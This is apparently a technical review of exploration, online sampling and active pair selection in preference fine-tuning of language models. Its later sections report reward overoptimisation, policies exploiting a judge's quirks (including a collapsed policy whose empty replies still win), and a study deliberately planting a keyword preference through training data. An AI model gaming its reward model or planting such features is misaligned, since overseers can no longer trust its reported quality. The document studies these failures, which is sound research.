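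They don't explain why this works. A possible reason is that the policy samples only from its five most likely tokens, so adding a positive constant to every push moves probability towards those five and away from the rest of the vocabulary. This may counteract the pushes against losing responses, which can otherwise shift probability to text that nobody has sampled or judged. If the responses were plain random samples from the policy, the constant would cancel out on average, because the probabilities must add up to one.

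The penalty term is unusual too. It ties the policy to a moving average of its own recent parameters, called the anchor, instead of to the original reference policy. After each update, the anchor becomes

$$\bar\theta_{t+1}=\eta\,\bar\theta_t+(1-\eta)\,\theta_{t+1},$$

where $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters and $\eta$ is between 0 and 1. With $\eta=0.99$, the anchor would lag about 100 updates behind. The penalty prevents sudden changes, but it sets no limit on how far the policy can eventually move. The bound of $e^{1/\beta}$ on how much more likely a rare response can become, which follows from a fixed reference policy, does not apply here.

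### Choosing the pair with the most uncertain outcome

The information-directed method keeps the online procedure but changes how it picks the pair for the rater. It adds an ensemble of 100 small networks to the reward model. Each member is the sum of a network trained on the labels and a fixed network, both with random starting weights. The fixed networks differ from member to member, so the members keep disagreeing about responses unlike any that the raters have judged. The method uses the ensemble only to choose pairs, and trains the policy on a separate, ordinary output of the reward model.

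Sixteen responses make 120 possible pairs. For each pair, every member $z$ predicts the chance $p_z$ that the first response wins, and the method sends the rater the pair with the largest variance:

$$(y_*,y'_*)=\arg\max_{y,\,y'}\;\operatorname{Var}_z\big[p_z(y\succ y'\mid x)\big].$$

Some invented predictions show which pairs this favours.

| Pair | Predictions of the 100 members | Variance |
|---|---|---|
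| Two paraphrases of one answer | All 50% | 0 |
| A good answer and gibberish | Half 97%, half 99% | 0.0001 |
| Two answers that differ in substance | Half 20%, half 80% | 0.09 |

The method measures disagreement about the probability of winning, not about the reward. If the members' estimates of a reward gap range from 4 to 6, the predicted chance of winning ranges only from 98.2% to 99.8%. If they range from −1 to 1, the spread in reward is the same, but the chance of winning ranges from 27% to 73%. The method therefore tends to avoid lopsided comparisons, from which a reward model learns little.

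Asghari and colleagues illustrate the rule with a prompt that asks whether a comment is negative or positive. The comment is that about 20% of people's water intake comes from foods such as lettuce and cucumbers. Among 16 responses, the pair with the smallest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." A rater's choice between these would show at most a preference in wording. The pair with the largest variance was "positive" and "Neutral." That choice shows whether raters prefer one of the two answers the prompt offered or a third that may describe the comment better.

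In a second example, about a 1933 order against hoarding gold, the least informative pair consisted of two nearly identical sentences. In the most informative pair, both responses gave the same reason for the order, but one supported it with a list of background points and the other with a quotation from the article.

The researchers chose both examples for being simple and extreme, and they used the reward model before it was trained. At that stage its members disagree only because their random weights differ, and they disagree more about texts that the underlying language model represents differently. The examples therefore show that the rule initially selects for differences in meaning, but not what it selects after thousands of labels.

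### Uncertainty is different from quality

The rule is a form of infomax, so it doesn't favour good responses. This was apparently its weakness in the 2024 experiment by Dwaracherla and colleagues, where the candidates always came from one fixed model.

In the 2026 experiment, each label improves the reward model, the reward model improves the policy, and the next 16 candidates are better on average. The rule still does not account for quality, but it chooses from better candidates. This may be why it did well, but Asghari and colleagues did not compare it with double Thompson sampling or any other active rule.

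The method therefore collects high-reward responses only indirectly, as the policy improves. It has no exploration bonus to make the policy generate unfamiliar responses.

### Where the tenfold saving comes from

With 20,000 labels, the information-directed method reached a win rate that offline training needed more than 200,000 labels to match. Asghari and colleagues illustrate the difference with both models' answers to a multiple-choice problem about how far a person walked at 10 km/h, given that they would have gone 20 km further at 14 km/h. The offline model's answer starts with the right equations, but an algebra error leads to a result of 33.33 km and the conclusion that none of the options is correct. The information-directed model's answer reaches the correct distance, 50 km, in two short steps.

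The comparison between the online and information-directed methods comes closest to isolating the effect of how pairs are chosen. Both update after every 64 labels and have 16 responses to choose from. The information-directed method also has a larger output network in its reward model, but the researchers found that a network of this type didn't improve the other methods. According to The Weekly Salt's *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, a newsletter review, periodic and plain online training both helped but did not match the information-directed method. Online updating and the choice of pairs therefore each contributed, and the saving from choosing pairs alone must be less than tenfold.

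For the same reason, one can't compare the tenfold figure with the two- to fivefold savings that Liu and colleagues reported for SEA. They measured those savings against passive online training, a much stronger baseline than offline training.

### The thousandfold figure is a projection

Asghari and colleagues also expect their method with 1 million labels to match offline training with 1 billion. They get this figure by fitting a curve to each method's win rate $w$ after $n$ labels and extending it:

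$$w(n)=1-0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}.$$

The curve passes through 50% at the fitted value $a$, and $b$ sets how quickly the win rate then approaches 100%. Every tenfold increase in labels multiplies the remaining distance to 100% by $10^{-b}$.

Write $b_{\mathrm{exp}}$ for the exploring method's exponent and $b_{\mathrm{off}}$ for the offline one. Setting the two curves equal shows that the saving, the number of offline labels that one exploring label replaces, grows in proportion to

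$$n^{\,b_{\mathrm{exp}}/b_{\mathrm{off}}-1}.$$

The saving rises from tenfold at 20,000 labels to 1,000-fold at a million only if the ratio of the exponents is about 2.2. The projection is sensitive to this ratio. From the same starting point, a ratio of 1.8 would give a saving of about 230-fold at a million labels, and a ratio of 2.5 would give about 3,500-fold.

The projection also extends to a billion labels, 5,000 times as many as in the experiment, which had 200,000 training prompts with one label each. That far out, the curve's assumed shape matters more than how well it fits the results. The formula assumes that both methods approach a win rate of 100%, which under the Bradley-Terry model would require an unlimited lead in reward. Offline training seems especially likely to level off below that, because its raters only see the starting model's responses. If it levelled off below the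 exploring method's win rate, no number of offline labels would be enough to match that method, and the saving would have no definite size. If the exploring method levelled off first, its saving would shrink with every further label.

### Would the saving survive outside the simulator?

The simulated rater chooses randomly, but always according to one fixed set of rewards and the same formula that the reward model assumes, whereas human raters disagree with one another and their majority preferences can be circular. The Weekly Salt is confident in the tenfold result within the simulator, but less confident that it would hold with real raters, other prompts or stronger models.

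The same simulator also supplied the training labels and judged the final models. A policy that learned to exploit its quirks would get a higher win rate, and a method that learns faster from the simulator could also learn those quirks faster. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Lee and colleagues (2026) show that such a measure can mislead. When they trained policies with online DPO against a weak judge, the win rate often exceeded 90% while accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by more than 10 points. Stronger judges did less damage, and Gemini 1.5 Pro is a strong judge, but Asghari and colleagues measured performance only by the simulator's win rate.

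Using human raters would also make scheduling difficult. The policy can't generate the next batch of responses until the labels for the last one are in, and 20,000 labels make 313 batches. If each batch took an hour to label, the raters would have to work around the clock for 13 days. A vendor that delivers labels once a week could not support the method.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have replicated the experiment. Replication would be hard, since Asghari and colleagues say they did not aim to give enough detail for it. For example, they give no value for the nudge, and they developed all four methods by trial and error. They tested only one policy size.

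The closest independent evidence comes from *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026), which used a different judge for the final test. Its method also works online with an ensemble and 20 responses per prompt, but it chooses prompts as well as pairs, an extension Asghari and colleagues had suggested. Each ensemble member votes for the best response. If the votes are split, the rater labels a pair. If the members largely agree, the ensemble labels a pair itself, and that label is used to train only the policy.

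With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, AERO reached a length-controlled win rate of 40.6% on AlpacaEval 2 after 6,600 labels from the rater, while passive online DPO reached 40.5% after 38,400. With Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, AERO reached 13.6% after 6,800 labels and online DPO 12.9% after 64,000. These savings of about sixfold and ninefold come from single training runs, and are partly due to labels the ensemble supplied in place of the rater, which these totals leave out. AERO's choice of prompts also helped, because a third model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, learned less from each label when Singhal and colleagues sent the rater the same share of prompts chosen at random. Their rater was also a reward model that always preferred the response it scored higher.

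## Does active exploration beat ordinary sampling from the current model?

Active exploration has beaten ordinary online sampling in several experiments, but usually by much less than ordinary online sampling beats offline training. In one test of exploration bonuses, the best bonus raised the final win rate from 91.2% to 92.8%. In another comparison, actively selecting pairs had no consistent benefit over choosing them at random. Many published gains reflect both exploration and the move from offline to online training, so it helps to know first how much that move gains by itself.

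### What online sampling gains without exploration

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared policies that differed only in where their training responses came from. A preference model with 11 billion parameters stood in for human raters and relabelled the response pairs in four public datasets on summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and chat. The offline policy learned directly from these pairs. The online policy generated new pairs throughout training, and a smaller preference model trained on the same labels judged them. Although the online policy received no new labels from the larger model, it generally won more comparisons than the offline policy at the same distance from the starting model, and its best result was higher on all four datasets.

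Better data did not close the gap between offline and online training. When Tang and colleagues saved every pair from the online run, shuffled them and trained a policy on them offline, only the chat policy came close to the online result. They then trained the offline policy on pairs in which the finished online policy had written both responses. All of this text was high-quality, but the offline policy ended up only slightly better than the starting model. Pairs from a model close to the starting one worked better. High-reward responses may therefore help most when they are only a little better than what the policy already writes, and online training produces such responses automatically. The policies in this experiment had only 770 million parameters.

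In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a large gap between offline and online training with a stronger model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained it with DPO on chat prompts, where a reward model picked the best and worst responses, and separately on maths problems, where a program checked the answers. The runs differed in how often the model that generated the responses received the latest weights.

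| Model that writes the responses | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | ArenaHard score | Math500 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 27.3% | 27.8 | 47.4% |
| Starting model throughout | 53.2% | 38.2 | 53.7% |
| Policy from up to 10 steps ago | 81.6% | 43.0 | 57.2% |
| Current policy | 83.1% | 50.4 | 58.7% |

With ordinary sampling from the current policy, the model scored 30 points higher on AlpacaEval 2 than with offline training. Most of this gain remained when the responses came from a slightly outdated policy, so developers don't need to update the model after every batch.

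Some of the advantage of online methods comes from using a separate preference model. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) gave offline and iterative DPO the same labelled pairs. For iterative DPO, they first trained a preference model on the pairs, then used it to label new responses over three rounds. With a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, iterative DPO reached an average win rate of 72.7%, against 63.3% for offline DPO. They also trained a model offline on the original pairs, with the preference model's predicted probabilities as additional soft labels. This reached 68.0%, closing about half the gap without generating any new responses.

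A fixed preference model can also make iterative training worse. When Zhang, Zhou and Cai flipped 45% of the labels, offline DPO had an average win rate of 37.6%, but iterative DPO fell to 19.3% after one round, 12.8% after two and 11.3% after three. The preference model had learned mostly noise, and every round trained the policy on the responses that the preference model scored highest and lowest. New labels from raters could have corrected some of these errors.

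### Exploration bonuses in a three-round test

The most direct comparison of exploration bonuses with ordinary online sampling uses three rounds of training on Llama-3-8B. Chen and colleagues and Zhang, Tang and colleagues both adopted this test from Xie and colleagues. A fixed reward model labels the pairs in every round and later judges the trained model against the starting model on AlpacaEval prompts. AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench, a set of questions scored out of 10, use other judges. These are the results after the third round, with the margins that Zhang, Tang and colleagues report:

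| Method | Win rate, AlpacaEval prompts | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 91.2 ± 0.5% | 36.1 ± 0.6% | 8.29 ± 0.34 |
| XPO | 91.6 ± 0.4% | 38.2 ± 0.7% | 8.21 ± 0.41 |
| POPO | 92.4 ± 0.7% | 40.1 ± 0.7% | 8.38 ± 0.38 |
| DEPO | 92.8 ± 0.4% | 41.6 ± 0.6% | 8.45 ± 0.36 |

The bonuses clearly helped on AlpacaEval 2. The starting model scored 10.2%, plain DPO added 26 points, and the best bonus added another 5.4. The differences on MT-Bench are well within the margins. In the column judged by the training reward model, DEPO's lead over plain DPO exceeds the margins, but XPO's does not.

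The larger gain on AlpacaEval 2 doesn't mean that the bonuses did better with an independent judge. A policy that already wins 91% of comparisons has little room to improve its win rate. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if a policy's reward lead over its opponent were the same on every prompt, raising the win rate from 91.2% to 92.8% would take 0.22 more reward, and raising it from 36.1% to 41.6% would take 0.23.

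The methods differ little on academic benchmarks. Plain DPO raised accuracy on GSM8K from 71.8% to 77.4%, and the best bonus added one more point. All four methods scored between 63.1% and 63.2% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

DEPO's bonuses saved an estimated 15% to 23% of the labels, assuming that rounds were of equal size and that plain DPO improved steadily between them. After two rounds, DEPO won 89.5% of comparisons on the AlpacaEval prompts. Plain DPO won 87.1% after two rounds and 91.2% after three, so it would have needed about 2.6 rounds to match DEPO's two. The same calculation with average rewards gives about 2.35 rounds.

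Exploration can't explain all of that saving. The bonus doesn't affect the data until the second round, yet DEPO already led plain DPO by 2.1 points after the first round, and its final lead was 1.6. Either the extra term in the loss improved the training itself, or the lead was partly chance. Results on held-out prompts like those in training fit exploration better, because DEPO led by only 0.2 points after the first round, then by 2.3 after the second and 1.6 after the third.

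The results also depend on the weight of the bonus. When Zhang, Tang and colleagues doubled DEPO's weight, its win rate fell to 89.6%, below plain DPO. With a tenth of the chosen weight it was 90.2%, also below plain DPO, although a weaker bonus should make DEPO behave more like plain DPO. Either DEPO has some other drawback that the bonus makes up for only when its weight is well chosen, or results vary between runs by more than the margins suggest.

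Longer responses may account for a small part of the advantage. In Chen and colleagues' evaluation, the average response length on AlpacaEval 2 was 2,257 for plain DPO, 2,346 for XPO and 2,358 for their method. They explain that lowering the probability of the comparison responses encourages longer outputs. AlpacaEval 2 corrects for length, but the win rates based on the reward model do not.

As in the comparison of second responses, the two papers are not independent evidence. Their AlpacaEval 2 scores for plain DPO, XPO and POPO differ by at most 0.04 points, so Zhang, Tang and colleagues probably reused the earlier models or results for these three methods and added only DEPO.

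### A test with programs instead of a reward model

Zhang, Tang and colleagues also tried the bonuses on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems, where a policy can't gain by exploiting a reward model's mistakes. The policy writes two programs for each problem, and the one that passes more test cases wins. Ties go to the program with fewer compilation or runtime errors. All the policies started from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct. The table shows the share of held-out problems each policy solved on its first attempt.

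| Policy | Easy problems | Medium problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 56.1% | 3.8% | 6.9% |
| After plain DPO | 57.6% | 14.5% | 8.7% |
| After XPO | 58.4% | 15.2% | 9.4% |
| After POPO | 58.2% | 15.0% | 9.2% |
| After DEPO | 62.5% | 18.8% | 9.7% |

DEPO gained more than 4 points over plain DPO on easy and medium problems, while XPO and POPO gained less than 1 point on every level. These figures come without margins of error. If a level had 100 test problems, an accuracy of 15% would have a standard error of 3.6 points, so even DEPO's lead could be partly luck. The starting model also solved fewer medium problems than hard ones, which suggests that the scores are noisy or that the difficulty labels don't suit this model.

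### When random pairs do just as well

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh and colleagues tested whether choosing which pairs to label improves online DPO. They used 10,000 examples for each of three tasks, which were harmlessness, helpfulness and following general instructions. The policies were Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, each first fine-tuned on the task's preferred responses. The judges were a weak reward model (DeBERTa), a strong one (Skywork), one trained for safety (Beaver) and three models from the GPT-5 family. For each combination of task, policy and judge, the active and random runs had the same number of labels, and each result averages three runs.

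The active rule, a version of APL, first picks the prompts on which the policy's responses have the highest entropy, estimated as the average of $-\log\pi(y\mid x)$ over several samples. This quantity adds up over tokens, so the rule favours prompts with long answers as well as those on which the policy is unsure. For the chosen prompts, it then picks the response pairs with the largest difference in implied reward.

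The second step selects a pair in which one response already has a much higher implied reward than the other, which is nearly the opposite of looking for an uncertain comparison. The label therefore changes the policy much only if it contradicts that ranking. At the start, the policy equals the reference policy, so all the implied rewards are zero and the second step has no basis for choosing.

Random pairs gave the higher average win rate in 17 of 27 combinations of task, policy and judge. The last two columns show the number of combinations in which average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks fell by more than 9 points.

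| Judge | Random pairs won more | Active pairs won more | Large accuracy loss, random | Large accuracy loss, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 7 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Beaver | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Skywork | 4 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| GPT-5 family | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Many of these differences are small, but random pairs did better than active pairs in all six comparisons with GPT-5 judges, sometimes by a lot. When GPT-5-mini judged Qwen3-1.7B on harmlessness, the policy trained on random pairs beat its starting model 85.1% of the time, compared with 66.4% for active pairs. In that case, the active rule scored only 0.2 points higher on the academic benchmarks.

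Oh and colleagues found one clear use for active selection, in training runs prone to collapse. When Gemma-2B was trained for harmlessness with DeBERTa as the judge, random pairs lowered its average benchmark accuracy by 12.4 points, while active pairs lowered it by 0.4. The damage from random pairs varied widely across the three runs, with a standard deviation of 14.1. The researchers suggest that active selection reduces this variation rather than the number of labels needed.

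Even this benefit is uncertain, because the active rule suffered similar losses on the general instructions. With DeBERTa as judge, active pairs lowered Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy by 9.4 points, while random pairs raised it by 1.1. With Skywork, two of the three policies lost more than 9 points under either rule. The large standard deviations suggest that about one run in three collapsed in each affected combination. If so, random pairs led to roughly six collapses and active pairs to three, out of 81 runs each, which is too few to show that active selection prevents collapse.

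A policy can collapse and still have a high win rate. In one run, Gemma-2B's responses to 16 test prompts averaged 206 characters before training, 97 after 100 steps and 4 after 300. By step 500 all 16 were empty, yet the policy's win rate under Beaver was above 70%. An empty response to a harmful request does no harm, which may explain the high win rate under a safety judge. Llama-3.2-3B, trained against DeBERTa, responded with a remark about an election when asked what naphthalene does.

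A policy can also lose other abilities without collapsing. Lanchantin and colleagues' online chat training did very well on AlpacaEval 2 but lowered accuracy on Math500 from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on chat and maths together instead raised maths accuracy to 57.3%.

Active selection also took about 20 times as long as random selection. One cycle of choosing pairs and updating the policy took 181 seconds on a GPU, compared with 9 seconds for random pairs. The extra time would matter less with human raters. If a cycle collected 64 labels, it would add under 3 seconds per label, probably less than a person needs to read two responses. But this selection rule did not reduce the number of labels needed, so the extra time was not worthwhile.

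### Why the results differ

The experiments with the largest savings differ from those with the smallest in several ways at once.

| Experiment | Baseline | What the method chooses or changes | How it measures uncertainty | Labels needed, relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asghari and colleagues | Offline training | When the policy updates, and which pair to label | Ensemble of 100 networks | About a tenth |
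| Liu and colleagues (SEA) | Passive online training | Which pair to label | Ensemble of 20 networks | A fifth to a half |
| Zhang, Tang and colleagues (DEPO) | Passive online training | What the policy writes | Coverage by past pairs | About four fifths |
| Oh and colleagues | Random pairs from the current policy | Which prompts and pairs to label | The policy's own probabilities | No consistent saving |

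The baseline explains part of the pattern, but not why SEA needed far fewer labels than passive online training while APL did not.

The way each method measures uncertainty explains that better. A single policy can be confidently wrong about a pair, with no disagreement between ensemble members to reveal the error. Liu and colleagues had already found that APL saved almost no labels with their largest model, while SEA still worked. Oh and colleagues tested only the APL rule, so their result is strong evidence against that rule but weak evidence against ensembles.

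Oh and colleagues think this is because modern models start out so capable that any two of their responses make a useful pair. They may be right, but their experiments don't establish it. With GPT-5 as judge, Qwen2.5-7B beat its starting model only 54.7% of the time after training on random pairs, and 49.0% after training on active ones. With so little improvement from training, the experiments could hardly show an advantage from choosing better pairs. Strong starting models can gain more than this, since Lanchantin and colleagues greatly improved Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with ordinary online sampling. Oh and colleagues also trained only policies with 7 billion parameters or fewer, and they leave open whether the same holds for models ten times larger.

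A short run may also miss a benefit of exploration that a longer run would show. An ensemble has to learn from some labels before its disagreements are informative about the rater, and the first labels improve a policy under almost any selection rule. In Dwaracherla and colleagues' experiment with a fixed language model, the advantage of exploration appeared to grow as labels accumulated.

Theory suggests that the strength of the KL penalty, β, also affects how much exploration helps. In Wu and colleagues' simulations, sampling without an exploration bonus performed about as well as methods that use optimistic estimates. But their guarantee for sampling without a bonus weakens sharply as β shrinks, so exploration should matter most when β is small and good responses are very rare. Zhang, Tang and colleagues ran DEPO with β at 0.1, 0.03 and 0.01, and its final win rates were 92.3%, 92.8% and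 92.1%. They did not run plain DPO at each setting, so we can't tell from these results whether a smaller β makes the bonus more valuable.

The bonuses may also be part of the problem. Li and colleagues attribute this to a lack of optimism in the bonuses' design, but a more likely reason is that they do little to raise the probability of rare responses under gradient training. On most test prompts, a better version of a familiar answer may also score higher than an unfamiliar kind of answer, and ordinary sampling is good at finding such improvements.

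### Cheaper ways to improve online training

Developers can save computing time by choosing prompts before the policy writes any responses. *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents one such method, DOTA. It uses the size of the gradient that a preference pair would produce to estimate how strongly the pair would change the current policy. Computing that gradient exactly would take a lot of computation and would also require the reference model. As long as the policy stays close to the reference model, a ratio of the two responses' probabilities under the current policy is a good enough substitute. DOTA works in rounds and generates responses for only a small share of the prompts.

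Compared with training on every prompt, DOTA cut computation to about a third without lowering performance across 13 tasks on Llama-3-8B and two smaller Qwen models. Training on a random third of the prompts would also have reduced computation, so the reduction alone doesn't show how much the selection rule contributed. Rules that choose pairs by the gap between the two responses' reward scores save less computation, because the policy must first generate responses to every prompt. They can also pick pairs that the policy already ranks correctly.

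Developers can also save time by less frequently updating the model that writes the responses. Between updates, it can answer many prompts in parallel while training continues. Lanchantin and colleagues found that waiting 10 steps between updates reduced performance only slightly, while waiting 100 steps worked for maths but made chat training unstable. The softer labels that Zhang, Zhou and Cai tested need no new responses. Compared with three rounds of iterative DPO, they cut training time from 2.67 hours to 1.55 but lowered the average win rate by about 5 points.

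## Does a higher reward mean better alignment?

A higher reward means better alignment only if the reward model matches the raters' preferences, and those preferences match what people would want on reflection. Exploration helps with the first condition because it collects labels on responses that the reward model may have scored wrongly. It doesn't help with the second, and it can cause mistakes that the raters share to do more harm.

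Suppose a customer asks a chatbot whether a camera is waterproof, and it replies, "Yes, you can take it swimming." The reward model gives this reply a score, which is the learned reward. A rater prefers the reply to a vaguer one because it is clear. The customer buys the camera and ruins it by taking it swimming, so on reflection they would have preferred the vaguer answer.

*RLHS* (2025) presents evidence of this gap between raters' judgements and people's real interests. When chatbots acted as consultants, people's feedback at the end of the conversation often misrepresented how useful the advice was, and training on that feedback made models serve people's goals less well. *RLHS* proposes using a language model to simulate what the person would do next and how it would turn out, and showing this to raters before they judge.

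### What new labels correct and what they reinforce

Optimism leads the policy to write responses whose reward may be overestimated. Let $u$ be the value of a response on reflection and $e$ the error that raters share about it. The labels depend on $u+e$. More labels average out raters' random mistakes and bring the reward model closer to $u+e$, which still includes the shared error.

Suppose the reference policy writes a certain kind of response once in 10,000 attempts, and its value on reflection is 0.5 below that of an ordinary response. The reward model overestimates its value by 1.5, so it scores it 1 above the ordinary response. With $\beta=0.1$, the optimal policy under this reward model writes this kind of response 69% of the time. If the raters judge correctly, it loses 62% of its comparisons with ordinary responses, and the next labels lower its score. If the raters share the reward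 model's error, it wins 73% of them, and each new round of labels supports the overestimate.

With plain sampling, the raters might not have seen this response, because a thousand pairs from the reference policy would have only about an 18% chance of including it. Passive exploration can therefore miss a bad response that raters like, as well as a good one.

Hiring more raters won't remove a shared error if the new raters make it too. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that working conditions can affect paid raters in the same way, which would shift their combined preferences even if each rater works independently. It presents this as a plausible, testable source of distortion but doesn't show that it is common.

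A reward model can also learn a preference that no rater has, because a comparison label records which response won but not why. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, deliberately trained a model to include an irrelevant keyword more often in its better responses. When the content was otherwise similar, the language model acting as rater preferred the version without the keyword 79% of the time. But it usually preferred the better responses, so the reward model learned to reward the keyword as well, and after training nearly every response contained it. In a survey, human raters' choices were linked to the keyword in the same way.

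Repeating the process with new labels made little difference in the second and third rounds. By the fifth, the keyword spread much more slowly, because both responses in most of the new pairs contained it and the labels no longer favoured it. But the win rate also rose more slowly. Exploration might help sooner if it found pairs in which only the worse response contained the keyword, though Hahm and colleagues did not test this. They also leave open whether ordinary training produces such links between quality and an unwanted feature.

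Optimism is useful for collecting labels but risky in a finished model, since no further labels will correct its overestimates. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) proposes a pessimistic method instead. It splits a fixed dataset into parts, trains a DPO policy on each, and makes a response likely only if all the policies do. Suppose three policies give a risky answer with probabilities of 80%, 80% and 5%, and otherwise give a safe one. Averaging the policies would give the risky answer a probability of 55%. The pessimistic rule takes the lowest probability for each answer, 5% for the risky one and 20% for the safe one, and rescales them to add up to 100%, which gives the risky answer 20%. The full method, which also adjusts for differences in scale between the policies, improved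 on DPO with several models of 7 to 34 billion parameters. Developers could explore optimistically during training and use a pessimistic rule for the final model, but all the policies will learn any error the raters share.

### How much overoptimization remains after several rounds

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) measured how closely the learned reward approaches the rater's judgement over four rounds of training. The policy had 410 million parameters, the learned reward models had 70 or 160 million, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model simulated the rater. In each round, the latest policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions and the simulated rater labelled them. The researchers then trained a new reward model and ran PPO against it for 6,000 steps.

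In the first round, the simulated rater's scores fell sharply once the policy's KL divergence from the fine-tuned model passed about 200. The corresponding figure in the 2022 Anthropic run was about 25, so 200 reflects very heavy training. By the fourth round, the scores no longer collapsed at that distance. The gap between the learned reward and the rater's score narrowed with each round, but the gains levelled off after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

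How much the rounds helped depended on what the researchers carried over from one to the next.

| Choice | What worked best | How the alternatives did |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for the reward model | All labels so far | The latest labels alone, or a sample of fixed size, gave lower scores |
| Reward to maximise | The latest reward model | Combining it with earlier ones added little, except with larger reward models |
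| Where the policy starts | The fine-tuned model | Starting from the last policy often failed; starting partway towards it gave steady but smaller gains |

By the fourth round, reward models trained on all the labels had 4,000 instead of 1,000, so their advantage may come partly from having more data. But reward models trained on only the latest 1,000 labels also prevented the collapse, which suggests that fresh responses help even without more data.

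When each round started from the previous round's policy, the policy overoptimized again in the second round and did not recover. Its responses had become less varied, so later training had few distinct responses to learn from. Exploration methods that keep training the same policy risk the same failure, because an overestimate in one round can harm the policy in ways that better labels in the next round don't fix.

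In this experiment, the simulated rater is correct by definition, so the results provide no evidence about errors that real raters share. All the responses came from passive sampling, and Wolf and colleagues did not test whether an exploration bonus would close the gap faster.

### When the policy shapes its own reward model

According to Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, retraining can also reinforce a reward model's errors. The reward model is retrained on the policy's responses, so every change to the policy also affects future rewards. Standard training misses this effect because it treats the reward model as fixed. The policy may then exploit a blind spot in the reward model, and the resulting data may make it worse. The researchers call this alignment collapse.

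Honest labels would normally correct a blind spot. In the researchers' small simulations, collapse was especially likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true reward, probably because fixing one error in such a model creates another. Switching to a larger reward model, with no other change, often gave much better results.

Their remedy, foresighted policy optimization (FPO), adds a correction to the reward of each response. In the simplest version, where the rater gives a numerical score, the correction is

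$$-\gamma\,\big(\hat r(x,y)-r(x,y)\big)\,\big\|\nabla_{\phi}\hat r(x,y)\big\|^2,$$

where $\hat r$ is the estimated reward, $r$ the true one, $\phi$ the reward model's parameters and $\gamma$ a weight. The squared gradient measures how much a training step on this response would change its score. FPO therefore penalises overrated responses and favours underrated ones, whereas an exploration bonus favours any response whose reward is uncertain.

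Developers don't know the true reward, so a practical version of FPO estimates the error from the reward model's last update. If that update lowered a response's score, the method assumes that the score is still too high.

Gauthier and colleagues tested both versions on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with a frozen Llama model as the rater. They then used a different model, Qwen3.5-9B, to compare the trained policies' answers on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions.

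| Method compared with standard training | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPO with the rater's true preferences | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Practical FPO | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |

The first version gets the rater's feedback on responses that are never labelled in standard training, so some of its lead may come from this extra feedback. The practical version's lead is statistically significant ($p=0.029$), but the test does not account for variation between training runs. These comparisons also don't show whether standard training made the model worse than it was at the start, which alignment collapse would predict.

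### Repeated rounds can exaggerate a small majority

Iterative training can go wrong even with a perfect record of what raters prefer. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, analyse this case for IPO, an alternative to DPO that maximises the chance of winning a comparison instead of the reward. For a single prompt, the policy after each round is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y)^{\alpha}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{1-\alpha}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb E_{y'\sim\mu_t}\big[P(y\succ y')\big]\right).$$

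The reference policy stays fixed when $\alpha=0$, and the latest policy replaces it every round when $\alpha=1$. A share $\lambda$ of the responses in $\mu_t$ comes from the current policy, and the rest come from a fixed source.

Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, and the model starts by writing each half the time. With $\beta=0.1$, one round multiplies the odds of A by $e$, or about 2.7. If the reference policy stays fixed, A's share settles at 73%. If the latest policy becomes the new reference after each round, the odds grow by the same factor every round, and after ten rounds the model writes A 99.995% of the time. The 40% who prefer B almost never get it, although nobody's preferences have changed. SELM, one of the methods with an exploration bonus, updates its reference policy this way.

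If the majority preferences are circular, the policy may go round in circles too. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability $\tfrac12+a$. A policy that mostly writes A then learns to write C, which beats A, then B and then A again. From an even start among the three responses, any small deviation grows into lasting oscillations if

$$\alpha^2+\frac{a^2\lambda^2}{3\beta^2}>1.$$

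In the example of three raters with circular majorities, each winner gets two votes out of three, so $a=1/6$.

| β | α | λ | Left side | Behaviour near the even mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0.93 | Returns to it |
| 0.05 | 0 | 1 | 3.70 | Oscillates |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.18 | Oscillates |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.48 | Returns to it |

The remedies follow from the formula. Developers can keep the reference policy at least partly fixed, take some of the responses from a fixed source, or use a larger β. A fixed reference policy and a large β also limit how much a rare but excellent response can gain, so they improve stability but weaken exploration. Even with a varied fixed source, training can still concentrate on one answer when preferences are consistent.

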